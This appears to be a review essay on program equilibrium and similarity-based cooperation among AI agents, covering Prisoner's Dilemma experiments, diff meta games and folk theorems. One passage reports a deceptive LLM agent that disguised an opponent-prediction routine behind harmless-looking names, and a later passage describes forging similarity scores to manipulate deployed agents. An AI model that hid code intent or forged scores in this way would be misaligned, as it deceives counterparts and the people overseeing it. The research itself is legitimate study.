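| Kimi K2 | 80.1% | 86.7% | 77.2% | 83.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | – | 83.4% | – |
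| o4-mini | 87.6% | – | 84.2% | – |

The last two models reason before they answer anyway, so they have only one score for each version. Obfuscation lowers the better models' scores by only a few points, which suggests that they follow the logic of the code and don't just recognise names like "tit for tat". The models made more mistakes on the 85 strategies that use randomness. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are much stronger.

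Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner conclude that code is a workable basis for cooperation, since an agent that can tell whether its opponent cooperates conditionally can decide to reciprocate. But the test doesn't measure that ability. Tit for tat and CooperateBot both cooperate in all ten rounds against a cooperator, so the correct answer for both is "yes". A principal choosing a program needs to know that tit for tat punishes defection, while CooperateBot can be exploited.

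### Language models writing programs for each other

In the main experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents based on Kimi K2, an open-weight model, write programs to play against each other. Each agent first described a strategy in words and then turned it into Python. The two programs played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each could read the other's current code as it played. The agents then saw each other's programs and the results, and wrote new ones. They did this ten times per run, with ten runs for each pairing.

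All agents were told to maximise their own score. Selfish agents were told nothing more, cooperative agents were told to do so as cooperatively as possible and without deceiving anyone, and deceptive agents were allowed to mislead the opponent, including through the code itself. The same agents also played the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a small grid. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2 points.

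All three types generally did best when paired with a cooperative agent. Selfish and deceptive agents exploited cooperative ones only moderately. Despite their instructions, the deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents. The selfish agents did best overall in the Coin Game, while the ranking in the Prisoner's Dilemma depended on the pairing.

One deceptive agent in the Coin Game noticed that its opponent always moved according to a simple rule. It planned a program that would predict the opponent's next move, and told the programmer (the same model in its second step) to hide the prediction behind harmless-looking function names and a decoy function. The final program included the prediction but not the decoy. The obfuscation results suggest that misleading names would do little to fool a good reader, though they might fool a careless one.

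Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated a population in which each type's share grows if it earns more than average and shrinks if it earns less. In the Coin Game, the selfish type took over from every starting mix. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were each stable. They call these outcomes approximate program equilibria. The approximation is loose, since the simulation compares only three types of instruction, not every program a principal could submit.

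### Cooperation from code or from reciprocity

It isn't clear how much of this cooperation came from reading code. Each match lasted ten rounds, so a program could cooperate by copying the opponent's previous move, without reading the opponent's code. The agents could also respond to the opponent's last program when writing their next one. Both are ordinary reciprocity that depends on repeated play, which program equilibrium doesn't need.

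The results suggest that much of the cooperation came from reciprocity. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner traced how each program used its opponent's code, and found that programs used it most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs also became simpler over time, as the agents replaced code analysis with variants of tit for tat. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that these strategies may explain the cooperative type's success in this game.

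The same doubt applies to an experiment in the paper's appendix that comes closer to similarity-based cooperation. DeepSeek-V3 wrote pairs of programs meant to cooperate with similar programs, not just identical ones. It wrote the two programs in each pair separately, and they then played 20 rounds, in ten runs. The programs cooperated in 85.5% of all moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

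But the instructions also recommended cooperating at first and suggested tit for tat as a fallback if the code analysis was inconclusive. Two programs that skipped the analysis and played tit for tat would always cooperate after mutual cooperation, however different their code was. The 305 cases therefore don't show that the programs detected similarity. A better test would be whether they defect against clearly dissimilar programs.

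The natural test for the main experiment is to play the base game once, with and without access to the opponent's code. Tit for tat would then have no earlier move to copy, and the agents would have to write their programs without having seen the opponent's previous ones. If selfish agents cooperated only when their programs could read each other's code, that access would be the likely explanation.

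### Strategies written in plain language

A program that can read its opponent's code may still be unable to make much use of it. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament where programs received each other's source code, the top three entries ignored it and played randomly. The programs in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment could search and parse code, but they couldn't ask a language model what the code meant.

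Glass removes this limitation by using short texts in ordinary English as strategies instead of code. A language model reads both players' texts and determines what the first player's strategy implies. That player, the "dictator", has 60 units and either shares them equally or keeps them all. Every strategy plays both roles against every other strategy and against itself.

Together, the two roles make a Prisoner's Dilemma. Glass assumes diminishing returns, with the utility of receiving v units equal to ln(1 + v). Sharing lowers the dictator's utility by ln 61 − ln 31 ≈ 0.68 and raises the recipient's by ln 31 ≈ 3.43, about 5.07 times as much. After rescaling, this is the usual payoff table with G ≈ 5.07.

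Nine strategies took part, with Claude Opus 4.6 making the decisions. The top three and bottom two were:

| Strategy | Rule | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share if the recipient would share with this strategy | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperative strategies, except those that are too generous | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | Treat recipients as they would treat someone who always shares | 57.7 |
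| Generous | Always share | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Always take | 40.4 |

The four strategies in between were also conditional. Since there was no history to react to, the cooperation among them had to come from the texts. GPT-5.6 Sol made the same decision as Claude Opus 4.6 in 79 of the 81 cases, and Claude Fable 5 did so in 78. Different wording is therefore a much smaller problem here than it is for CliqueBot.

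But the ranking depends on which strategies take part, and everyone submitting Selfish is still an equilibrium. The conditional strategies also differ in how they treat Generous. Cooperation coalition takes from Generous because Generous supports defectors, and Chivalry takes from any strategy that takes from Generous. Glass simulated populations in which higher-scoring strategies spread. Under strong selection, about 80% of 2,000 random starting mixes ended with Generous and Chivalry almost extinct. In the other 20%, both survived and Cooperation coalition nearly disappeared.

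Mirror has the same circularity as CopyBot. When it meets a copy of itself, sharing and taking are both consistent with its rule. The two copies share only because the language model resolves the ambiguity that way, which Glass calls "a disposition of the arena". A model less inclined to assume cooperation could read the same two texts and have both copies take.

Short, readable strategies solve the size problem only if they fully determine what the players do. A Python program does, so an opponent can ignore the language model that wrote it. Glass's texts need an interpreter, but both players use the same one and neither can change it. If each principal also supplied its own language model, two identical texts could lead to different actions. Each model would again have to analyze a network about as large as itself to predict the other side's move.

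## Replacing the source code with a similarity score

CliqueBot, FairBot and ε-GroundedFairBot all need the opponent's complete code. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* gives three reasons for avoiding this requirement. First, full transparency is rare in the real world, while partial transparency is common. Second, full transparency allows too many equilibria. Some are very unequal, and in some games, some are worse for everyone than the equilibria of the base game. Third, learning is hard under full transparency, because if two neural networks read each other's code, at least one has to process an input as large as itself.

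The proposed replacement is a diff value, a single number that measures how different the two policies are. If a principal makes their policy less cooperative, this number changes, and the other policy can react strongly enough to deter defection under the x/G condition.

### The diff meta game

Each principal submits a policy, π₁ or π₂. A policy here is a function that takes a number and returns an action, or a probability for each action. A *diff function* takes the two policies and produces two numbers, d₁ for the first policy and d₂ for the second. The numbers can include random noise, so they may differ. Each policy then acts on its own number, and principal i receives

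Vᵢ(π₁, π₂) = E[uᵢ(π₁(d₁), π₂(d₂))],

where E is the average over any randomness. Equilibrium has the same meaning as in the program meta game.

This set-up avoids the endless loop that can arise when two programs simulate each other. The diff function compares the policies as complete functions, including how each would act on numbers it never receives, so it can produce the numbers before either policy acts.

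The definition allows any diff function. The digits of d₁ could encode all of π₂, which would bring back full transparency. At the other extreme, the number could be the same for every pair of policies, which would leave the principals with the base game. If the number is 0 for identical policies and 1 for all others, a policy that cooperates only at 0 behaves like CliqueBot. The interesting diff functions are those that reflect some natural idea of how differently the two policies make the decision at hand.

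The score also has to be credible. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* suggests that a mediator who wants the two sides to cooperate could supply it. The principals would not have to show each other their code, but the mediator would still need a way to compare the policies, and both principals would have to trust the result. Alternatively, the agents might be able to see that their policies came from the same code base. This needs no mediator but gives weaker evidence, since two principals can use the same code base and give their agents different instructions.

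*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* points out that the earlier paper takes the construction of the score as given, and proposes calculating one from the agents' observed behaviour, such as how often two language models give the same answers to benchmark questions. Nobody has to reveal any code or weights. But the models' similarity on the benchmark may differ from their similarity in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

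A diff value also differs from a record of past play. Suppose two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma, and before each round they see a 0 if their actions have matched in every round so far and a 1 otherwise. Cooperating at 0 and defecting at 1 is an equilibrium if they play indefinitely and care enough about later rounds. This resembles cooperation based on similarity, but the players cooperate because defecting now would lower their payoffs in later rounds, and a diff meta game has no later rounds.

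### An example with thresholds

The simplest useful policies are threshold policies, which cooperate if the number they receive is at or below a threshold θ and defect otherwise. If each principal chooses only θ, the natural measure of difference is |θ₁ − θ₂|, the gap between the thresholds. Each policy receives this gap plus its own noise Z, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

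If principal 1 submits a threshold of 1/2 and principal 2 submits 3/4, the gap is 1/4. Policy 1 cooperates if 1/4 + Z is at most 1/2, which has probability 1/4. Policy 2 cooperates if 1/4 + Z is at most 3/4, which has probability 1/2.

Now suppose that both submit a threshold of 1. The gap is 0, so neither policy ever sees a number above 1. Both always cooperate, and with G = 3 each principal gets 3. If principal 1 lowers the threshold to 1 − δ, where δ is at most 1/2, the following happens:

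1. The gap rises from 0 to δ.
2. Policy 2 cooperates if δ + Z ≤ 1, which has probability 1 − δ.
3. Policy 1 cooperates if δ + Z ≤ 1 − δ, which has probability 1 − 2δ.
4. Principal 1 gets 3(1 − δ) + 2δ = 3 − δ.

Lowering the threshold therefore loses principal 1 an amount δ. If δ is more than 1/2, policy 1 already defects all the time, so lowering the threshold further only makes policy 2 defect more. Raising the threshold above 1 doesn't help either. Policy 1 already cooperates all the time, and the larger gap makes policy 2 defect more often. With principal 2's threshold fixed at 1, the results are:

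| Principal 1's threshold | Policy 1 cooperates | Policy 2 cooperates | Principal 1 gets | Principal 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 100% | 75% | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 3 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 90% | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 75% | 2.75 | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1 | 1 |

Lowering policy 1's threshold makes policy 1 stricter and also increases the difference that both policies receive. Only the second change affects policy 2, so policy 1's cooperation falls twice as fast. In the x/G condition, x is 2δ and y is δ, so the deviation raises principal 1's payoff whenever G is below 2. With G = 1.5, for example, principal 1 gets 1.5(1 − δ) + 2δ = 1.5 + 0.5δ. Lowering the threshold to 1/2 gives 1.75 instead of 1.5, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium.

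Exact copying works for any G above 1. The threshold policies need a larger G because they respond more mildly than CliqueBot, but mistakes lower their payoffs much less. If two principals aim for the same threshold and one submits 0.9 instead of 1, they get 2.9 and 2.5, whereas two mismatched CliqueBots get 1 each.

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* identifies all the equilibria when G is at least 2. Either both thresholds are 0 or less, so both policies always defect, or both thresholds equal some θ above 0 and no higher than 1. In the second case, both policies cooperate with probability θ, and with G = 3 each principal gets 3θ + (1 − θ) = 1 + 2θ. A shared threshold of 1/2 therefore gives each principal 2.

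Thresholds above 1 can be exploited. If both principals submitted 2, principal 1 could switch to 1. The gap would then be 1, so policy 1 would always defect. Policy 2 would never receive a number above 2, so it would always cooperate, and principal 1 would get 4.

This improves on the equilibria of Tennenholtz's theorem. There are still infinitely many equilibria, and the principals still have to settle on one. But both prefer a threshold of 1 to any other, so they have no reason to bargain. The outcome in which one principal gets 1.5 and the other 3.5 is no longer an equilibrium.

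### Policies of any shape

In the example, a principal can submit only a threshold, whereas CliqueBot's equilibrium holds even when a principal can submit any program. The appendix of *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* partly closes this gap by letting a policy be almost any curve that gives a probability of cooperating for each number the policy might receive. The difference between two policies is the average vertical distance between their curves over a fixed range.

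For instance, suppose the range runs from 0 to 1, the noise runs from 0 to 1/2, and both principals submit the policy that cooperates with probability 1 − d when it receives the number d. Because the two policies are identical, d is only noise, which averages 1/4. Each policy therefore cooperates with probability 3/4 on average, and each principal's expected payoff is 3 × ¾ + ¼ = 2.5.

Suppose principal 1 now submits a curve that is an average distance Δ from the original. Policy 2 receives numbers that are higher by Δ, so its cooperation falls by Δ. Policy 1's cooperation falls by Δ for the same reason, but principal 1 can reduce it further because the numbers policy 1 receives now lie between Δ and Δ + ½, only half of the range. Principal 1 can lower the curve by an average of 2Δ over this half and leave the rest unchanged. Policy 1's cooperation then falls by 3Δ in total, so the deviation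 benefits principal 1 if G is below 3.

The minimum G is higher here than in the threshold example, where it is 2, because the principals have more ways to deviate. A deviator can make changes in the situations where they most affect its own behaviour, while the score also averages over situations where changes don't matter. A good score would give the most weight to the situations that actually arise.

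### Noise in the score

In the threshold example, a very noisy score sustains cooperation as well as a less noisy one. If the noise runs from 0 to 100 instead of from 0 to 1, the principals can multiply their thresholds by 100, which leaves every probability of cooperating and every payoff unchanged. Even with thresholds as high as 100, a principal who lowers theirs to 50 causes the other policy to defect half the time.

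Removing the noise altogether leaves only one cooperative equilibrium, in which both thresholds are exactly 0, which is CliqueBot's rule again. Higher thresholds can be exploited. For example, suppose both principals submit a threshold of 1 and principal 1 switches to 0.4. The gap of 0.6 is above policy 1's threshold but below policy 2's, so policy 1 defects, policy 2 cooperates, and principal 1 gets 4. This works because, without noise, a difference below a policy's threshold has no effect on what the policy does. With noise, even a small difference sometimes takes a policy over its threshold, so the probability of defection rises gradually with the difference.

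If the noise has no upper limit, as with the normal distribution, full cooperation is impossible in equilibrium. A policy with any finite threshold would sometimes defect by accident. A policy that never defected would have to cooperate whatever number it received, so the other principal could defect without causing any reaction.

Partial cooperation is still possible. For G = 2 and noise with a single peak, *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* proves that the equilibria are exactly the pairs of equal thresholds that are no higher than the peak. With normal noise, half the distribution lies below the peak, so each policy cooperates at most half the time and each principal gets at most 1.5.

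When the threshold is above the peak of the noise distribution, few noise values lie just below it, so a principal who lowers their policy's threshold slightly causes little extra defection by the other policy. The noise cutoff for the deviator's own policy moves down twice as far, into a part of the distribution where values are more common, so that policy's defection increases by more than twice as much. This difference matters less when G is larger. Applying the x/G condition to normal noise with G = 3 gives equilibria in which each policy cooperates up to about 96% of the time, for a payoff of about 2.9.

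### Forged scores

A principal who means to defect would like the other principal's policy to receive a difference of 0. Suppose both principals always try to forge the number that the other's policy receives. Each attempt fails with probability p, and the policy then receives the correct number with no sign of the attempt. Otherwise it receives 0.

If both principals submit a threshold of 1, forgery changes nothing as long as neither deviates, since both policies cooperate anyway. Now let principal 1 switch to a policy that always defects. Principal 1 gains 1 from defecting. Policy 2 cooperates when the forgery succeeds and defects when it fails, so its cooperation falls by p and principal 1 loses G·p. Defecting doesn't pay if G·p is at least 1, or equivalently if

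p ≥ 1/G.

With G = 3, full cooperation can therefore survive even if forgeries succeed two times in three. The condition printed in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* is G·p ≥ 0, which is true for every p, so it can't be what was intended. Small reductions in the threshold need no separate condition on p because forgery shrinks their effects on both policies by the same factor. A player still gains nothing from them if G is at least 2.

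Equilibria with low thresholds fail at lower rates of successful forgery. If both thresholds are θ, each policy cooperates with probability 1 − p + pθ, because it always cooperates after a successful forgery. A principal who switches to always defecting gains 1 − p + pθ and loses G·pθ. With G = 3 and p = 1/2, switching raises the principal's payoff if θ is below 1/2.

The fraction 1/G also appears in an earlier model by economists. Block and Levine (2015), in *Codes of Conduct, Private Information and Repeated Games*, let each player choose a "code of conduct", which is a rule for responding to a signal. The signal indicates whether both players have chosen the same code, but it can be wrong. Let q be the probability that it correctly reports a difference, and f the probability of a false alarm when the codes are the same. Players who cooperate unless they see a report of a difference are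 in equilibrium, for the payoffs used here, if

q ≥ 1/G + (1 − 1/G)f.

With no false alarms, this is the same as the condition for forged scores. False alarms raise the required detection rate because they make players defect on partners who haven't deviated, so a player has less cooperation to lose by deviating. With G = 3 and f = 0.1, the signal has to detect at least 40% of deviators, and each player gets 2.8.

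Block and Levine also show that a weak signal can be enough when the game is repeated. In their example, G is 5 and there are no false alarms, so a single round requires a detection probability of 1/5. With two or more rounds, players can punish a defection they observe as well as one they detect in advance, and only the last round is a problem. The required probability is then 1/(4T + 2) for T rounds, or 1/42 for ten.

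In *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Imitation*, Levine and Pesendorfer (1999) study a large population whose members mostly copy successful strategies and meet in random pairs. When players can tell for certain whether they are using the same strategy, the population ends up cooperating fully. Adding a single strategy that can pass for any other eliminates this cooperation in the long run.

Unreliable recognition can do harm. In one of Levine and Pesendorfer's examples, players can trade, refuse to trade, or pay to hurt the other player. At some intermediate levels of signal accuracy, the population settles on refusing to trade with players who appear similar and hurting those who appear different, which leaves everyone worse off than if there were no signal.

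### Tags and green beards

The score has to depend on the policy itself. Suppose each principal submits a policy and a *tag*, which can be any number from 1 to 100, and each policy receives the other principal's tag as input. Two principals could both choose tag 37 and submit the policy "cooperate with tag 37". But either could then keep the tag and switch to a policy that always defects. The other policy would receive the same tag and still cooperate. Since y is zero, a principal gains from any cut in cooperation, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome.

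Research on evolution has nevertheless found cooperation based on tags. In the simulations in *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity* (Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod, 2001), each agent has a tag between 0 and 1 and a tolerance. It helps another agent, to its own disadvantage, if their tags differ by no more than its tolerance. This is like a threshold policy, except that the agent compares tags instead of policies. The agents often helped one another, even though those who helped less had an advantage.

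This cooperation isn't an equilibrium. *A Minimal Model for Tag-based Cooperation* describes "tides of tolerance", in which a cluster of agents with similar tags becomes dominant and gradually grows more tolerant until it dies out. By then, another cluster may have formed around a different tag. Cooperation persists in the population because new tags keep replacing those that defectors have learned to exploit. Two principals who each submit one policy for one game can't rely on this kind of turnover.

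The model also restricts defection. An agent's tolerance can't be negative, so agents always help others with an identical tag. In *Does similarity breed cooperation?*, Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2002) report Roberts and Sherratt's objection that if agents with identical tags could choose how to behave, the tag would stop being a reliable guide to behaviour. In a diff meta game, a principal can make that choice, but choosing a less cooperative policy changes the score.

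Biologists know the same problem from the *green-beard effect*. William Hamilton imagined a gene that makes its carriers recognisable and makes them help other carriers, and Richard Dawkins later suggested a green beard as the recognisable trait. A mutant that had the beard but didn't help others would receive help without giving any, and would spread. *Green beards in the light of indirect genetic effects* explains that the trait and the helping therefore have to come from the same gene or very closely linked ones, which is why biologists expect green beards to be rare.

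A few such genes do seem to exist, including one in fission yeast. According to *A gradient green-beard gene in fission yeast*, the gene produces a surface protein that makes carriers clump together, which protects them from stress. The protein is both the label and the cause of the clumping, so the label is hard to fake. But cells without the gene reduced the fitness of carriers when the two grew together, probably by competing with them.

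Green beards show why a label has to be tied to behaviour, but they don't create cooperation in the same way as a similarity score. Suppose that one individual can keep 1 unit of food or give G > 1 units to another, who has no choice to make. If both carry the green-beard gene, the gene causes its carrier to give, because the recipient's success also spreads copies of the gene. In a diff meta game, principal 1 would keep the food, because they care only about their own payoff and principal 2's policy has no way to respond.

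A score based on benchmark answers could be little better than a tag. If a principal can train a model to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma without changing its answers on the benchmark, the other side's model will receive the same score and keep cooperating. Preventing this would require either benchmark questions whose answers are hard to change without changing what the model does in the game, or principals who cannot retrain their models after the test. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* warns that people could use fabricated scores to manipulate deployed agents, and advises against relying on unverifiable scores.

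## Which outcomes a similarity score can support

In the threshold example, every equilibrium pays the two principals equally, but a different score can make a very unequal outcome an equilibrium of the same base game. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* proves one theorem about which outcomes some score can support and another about when the best equilibrium pays both principals equally.

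### A folk theorem with one bit of information

The first result is a folk theorem for two-player games with finitely many actions. The principals can submit any threshold policy, including ones that randomise on either side of the threshold. A pair of strategies is then the outcome of an equilibrium under some diff function if and only if it is individually rational. Tennenholtz's theorem for exact-copy programs covers the same outcomes.

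The lower bound on equilibrium payoffs is the same as for exact-copy programs. However similarity is scored, a principal can submit a policy that ignores the score and guarantees their minimax payoff, so no equilibrium gives anyone less.

For the other direction, choose an individually rational pair of strategies, s₁ and s₂. Each principal submits a policy with a threshold of 1/2. The policy plays that principal's strategy from the chosen pair if it receives a 0, and the strategy that holds the other player to the minimax payoff if it receives a 1. The diff function gives both policies a 0 if the principals submitted exactly these two policies, and a 1 otherwise. If nobody deviates, the policies play s₁ and s₂. If one principal deviates, the other's policy receives a 1 and punishes the deviator, as in Tennenholtz's proof.

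This score has no noise, is the same for both policies and takes only two values, so one bit of information is enough to support every outcome on the list.

The unequal outcome in which principal 1 gets 1.5 and principal 2 gets 3.5 is an example. With G = 3, the two policies are:

| | On receiving 0 | On receiving 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy 1** | Cooperate | Defect |
| **Policy 2** | Cooperate with probability 1/2 | Defect |

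When both receive a 0, the principals get 1.5 and 3.5. A principal who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1.

This score is a very strange measure of difference. If principal 1 tried for a fairer split by submitting a copy of policy 2, the two policies would be identical, but the score would be 1 and both would defect. The score is 0 only for two policies that cooperate at different rates. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023), Oesterheld calls the way such equilibria arise "very non-natural".

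Some scores can support outcomes that are worse for both principals than any equilibrium of the base game. This can't happen in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual defection already gives each player the minimax payoff. Suppose each player has a third action, attacking, which earns the attacker nothing and lowers the other player's payoff by 3. Defecting is still the best action in the base game whatever the other player does, so mutual defection, at 1 each, is still the only equilibrium. But the minimax payoff falls to 1 − 3 = −2. Now suppose both principals choose a policy that, on receiving a 0, attacks half the time and defects otherwise, and on receiving a 1, always attacks. If the score is 0 when both use this policy and 1 when either deviates, each principal earns ½ − 1½ = −1. A deviator would get at most −2, so this is an equilibrium.

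### Whoever designs the score selects the outcome

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* correctly summarises its folk theorem as showing that a single number allows the same cooperative outcomes as full transparency. But under full transparency, one program meta game has an equilibrium for every outcome on the list, whereas here the score is tailored to the outcome, so each outcome has its own meta game.

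Any one of these games may have very few equilibria. For example, if each principal submits a single policy instead of choosing one at random, the score that supports payoffs of 1.5 and 3.5 supports only one other outcome, mutual defection. Every pair of policies except the expected one gets a score of 1. A principal in such a pair could switch to a policy that always defects, and the score would stay at 1, so the other policy's action wouldn't change. The switch would raise the principal's payoff unless the principal's policy was already defecting, so such a pair can be an equilibrium only if both policies defect.

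Under full transparency, the principals must choose among many equilibria, but the designer of a tailored score largely makes that choice for them. A mediator who wanted each principal to receive a payoff of 3 could use a score that tests whether both policies cooperate at 0, while one who favoured principal 2 could use the score above. If the principals have a say in the score, they may bargain over the score instead of the equilibrium.

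Duclaux and colleagues make the designer's role explicit in a related model, where each program receives a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might be. A designer controls this information, as in information design, a branch of economics that studies how to influence decisions by choosing what people can observe.

A designer can also leave the choice of outcome open. The score could be 0 for every pair of policies on a long list, as long as each policy appears in only one pair. Such a list can cover every individually rational outcome. (When the score is always 0 or 1, thresholds of 1/4 and 1/3 have the same effect, so the designer can use them as labels to distinguish policies meant for different outcomes.) The principals would then again have to select among all these outcomes, and each policy would receive only one bit of information.

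The one-bit result is also little help in judging how much transparency cooperation needs. A score of 0 identifies policy 1's opponent exactly, because only one opposing policy produces that score. Whoever calculates the score must therefore examine both policies closely enough to recognise that pair.

No designer can eliminate mutual defection as an equilibrium, because a policy that always defects does so regardless of the score it receives. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, in their model too, base-game equilibria in which nobody randomises remain equilibria whatever information the designer provides.

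### Conditions for an equal outcome

A score that measures similarity in any ordinary sense shouldn't favour one principal, and the paper's second theorem gives conditions under which it doesn't. Two of the conditions concern the base game. First, it must be symmetric, meaning that if the players swap actions, they also swap payoffs. If Rose's cap were worth 3 to Bill but Bill's were worth 5 to Rose, mutual cooperation would give Bill 3 and Rose 5, and there would be no reason to expect equal payoffs. Second, the payoffs must be additive, meaning that each action contributes a fixed amount to each player's payoff, as in the game used here. The common version of the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 isn't additive, because defecting gains a player 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector.

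The other three conditions concern the score:

- It must be symmetric. Swapping the principals' policies must not change how different they appear, and neither policy may receive systematically better information than the other. The threshold example meets this condition because both policies receive the same gap plus noise of the same kind.
- It must be lowest for copies. If principal 2 submits a copy of policy 1, policy 1 must be at least as likely to receive a low number as it would be against any other policy. The score that supports 1.5 and 3.5 fails, since it gives a 1 to two copies of policy 2 and a 0 to a mismatched pair.
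- High scores must reveal little. A principal must be able to play any strategy while making the other policy respond, as far as the score allows, as it would to a very different opponent. In other words, there must be many ways to be different. A score that was high only for opponents that always cooperate would fail, because a high number would then be a promise of cooperation.

The simplest score that meets all three conditions is an exact-copy test, which is 0 for identical policies and 1 for all others.

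Under these conditions, any equilibrium that is not Pareto-dominated by another equilibrium gives both principals the same payoff. The theorem covers threshold policies, whatever strategies they use above and below the threshold, but not policies that change gradually with the similarity score.

An exact-copy test under full transparency allows unequal equilibria, because Tennenholtz's program can check which player it is acting for. A policy in a diff meta game receives only a number, so two identical policies that receive the same number act alike.

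### Copying the better-off policy

The proof relies on an option that the worse-off principal always has, which is to submit a copy of the other's policy. Suppose again that G = 3, that policy 1 always cooperates, and that policy 2 cooperates half the time, so the principals get 1.5 and 3.5. If the score meets the conditions, this can't be an equilibrium:

1. Principal 1 could switch to always defecting in a way that makes policy 2 treat it as very different. The condition on high scores guarantees a policy that does this, at least approximately. Principal 1 would gain 1 from defecting, so the original pair can be an equilibrium only if policy 2 cooperates less above its threshold than below it.
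2. Principal 1 could instead submit a copy of policy 2. Because the score is lowest for copies, policy 2 would receive numbers above its threshold no more often than before. By step 1, it would still cooperate at least half the time.
3. Because the score is symmetric, both copies would cooperate with the same probability c, which is at least 1/2. Principal 1 would get 3c + (1 − c) = 1 + 2c, which is at least 2 and so better than 1.5.

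The same argument applies to every unequal outcome of this Prisoner's Dilemma, because the worse-off principal is always the one whose policy cooperates more. The conditions therefore rule out all unequal equilibria in this game.

In other additive games, an unequal equilibrium can exist, but only alongside a better one. Suppose each player can help, which raises the other's payoff by 1, or do nothing, and neither action affects the player's own payoff. If player 1 always helps and player 2 never does, player 1 gets 0 and player 2 gets 1. Neither can gain by switching, and player 1 would still get 0 by copying player 2's policy. But if player 2 copies player 1's policy, both get 1, which is also an equilibrium. The general theorem therefore covers only equilibria that no other equilibrium dominates.

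### Unique payoffs, but not unique policies

All undominated equilibria must have the same payoffs. If one gave each principal 2 and another gave each 3, the second would dominate the first. So if an undominated equilibrium exists, it gives both principals the same payoff, and no other equilibrium is better for either of them.

The policies needn't be unique. For example, two policies might each cooperate below a threshold and defect above it, one with a threshold of 1/4 and the other with 3/4. They respond identically to 0 and to 1, but they are different functions, so a strict exact-copy test gives them a score of 1 and both defect. Two principals who each want a payoff of 3 can therefore fail to cooperate, just as two people can if they write CliqueBot differently.

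The theorem doesn't guarantee cooperation. A score that gives every pair the same number meets all three conditions, but it leaves the principals playing the base game, where the only equilibrium payoffs are 1 each.

There may also be no undominated equilibrium. For instance, an exact-copy test might fail to recognise copies that cooperate with certainty at a score of 0. Such a test would support every equal payoff from 1 up to, but not including, 3, so there would always be a slightly better equilibrium. This score is contrived, and in the AXRP interview Oesterheld treats the possibility as a technicality.

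Mutual defection remains an equilibrium even when a cooperative equilibrium is the best one. But both principals prefer to cooperate, and trying to do so can be risk-free. Under an exact-copy test, the score is 0 if the two policies are identical and 1 if they differ. A policy that cooperates at 0 and defects at 1 does at least as well as one that always defects, whatever the other principal submits, because it cooperates only with a copy of itself.

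A similarity score can also support bad equilibria other than mutual defection. In the game with attacks, the exact-copy test supports mutual cooperation, which gives each principal 3, but also the outcome that gives each −1, since both can submit the same aggressive policy. The theorem applies to this game, which is symmetric and additive, but describes only its best equilibrium.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* defines a different kind of equilibrium, in which high similarity does eliminate mutual defection. Here b is the probability that if one player changes strategy, the other makes the same change. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who increases cooperation by x loses x and expects to gain G·b·x. Full cooperation is therefore the only equilibrium if b is above 1/G, and mutual defection is the only one if b is below 1/G. With G = 2, the cutoff is 1/2, as in the paper.

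This stronger conclusion needs the stronger assumption that each player treats their own choice as evidence about what the other will choose, much as in Rapoport's argument. Philosophers associate this reasoning with evidential decision theory. In a diff meta game, mutual defection remains an equilibrium because neither principal expects the other to switch too.

### A Prisoner's Dilemma with Chicken inside it

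*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* gives counterexamples to show why the theorem needs its conditions. The most important one drops additive payoffs. Two players can defect or cooperate, but if they both cooperate they also play Chicken, in which each can dare or swerve:

| | Defect | Dare | Swerve |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defect** | 0, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Dare** | −5, 5 | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
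| **Swerve** | −5, 5 | 1, 3 | 1, 1 |

The score is 0 if neither policy would ever defect at a score of 0, and 1 otherwise. Suppose policy 1 dares at 0, policy 2 swerves at 0, and both defect at 1. Principal 1 then gets 3 and principal 2 gets 1. If either switches to a policy that defects at 0, both policies defect and that principal gets 0. Principal 2 would also get 0 by switching to daring, and principal 1 would get only 1 by switching to swerving. This pair of policies is therefore a Pareto-optimal equilibrium, and so is its mirror image, in which principal 1 gets 1 and principal 2 gets 3.

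Principals can use the score to decide whether to cooperate, but not to decide which of them swerves. If both submit the policy that dares, each gets 0, which is no better than mutual defection. The copying argument fails for the same reason: daring yields 3 only against an opponent that swerves, so the worse-off principal can't also get 3 by copying the other's policy.

A stricter score would restore equality. Under an exact-copy test, both policies must dare with the same probability d, so each principal gets (1 − d)(1 + 3d). This is highest at d = 1/3, where each gets 4/3. The principals would have no reason to disagree, but they would get 8/3 between them instead of 4. If the policies could share a coin toss to decide who dares, each principal would have an expected payoff of 2.

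### When the less informed player does better

Another counterexample uses the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma and gives one player worse information. Policy 1 receives a 0 if the policies are identical and a 1 if they aren't. Policy 2 receives the same, except that when the policies are identical it sometimes gets a false alarm, say a 0.9 with probability 0.1.

Both principals submit a policy that cooperates if the score it receives is at most 1/2 and defects otherwise. Policy 1 always receives a score of 0, so it cooperates. Policy 2 defects when it gets a false alarm, so it cooperates only 90% of the time. With G = 3, principal 1 gets 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 and principal 2 gets 3 + 0.1 = 3.1.

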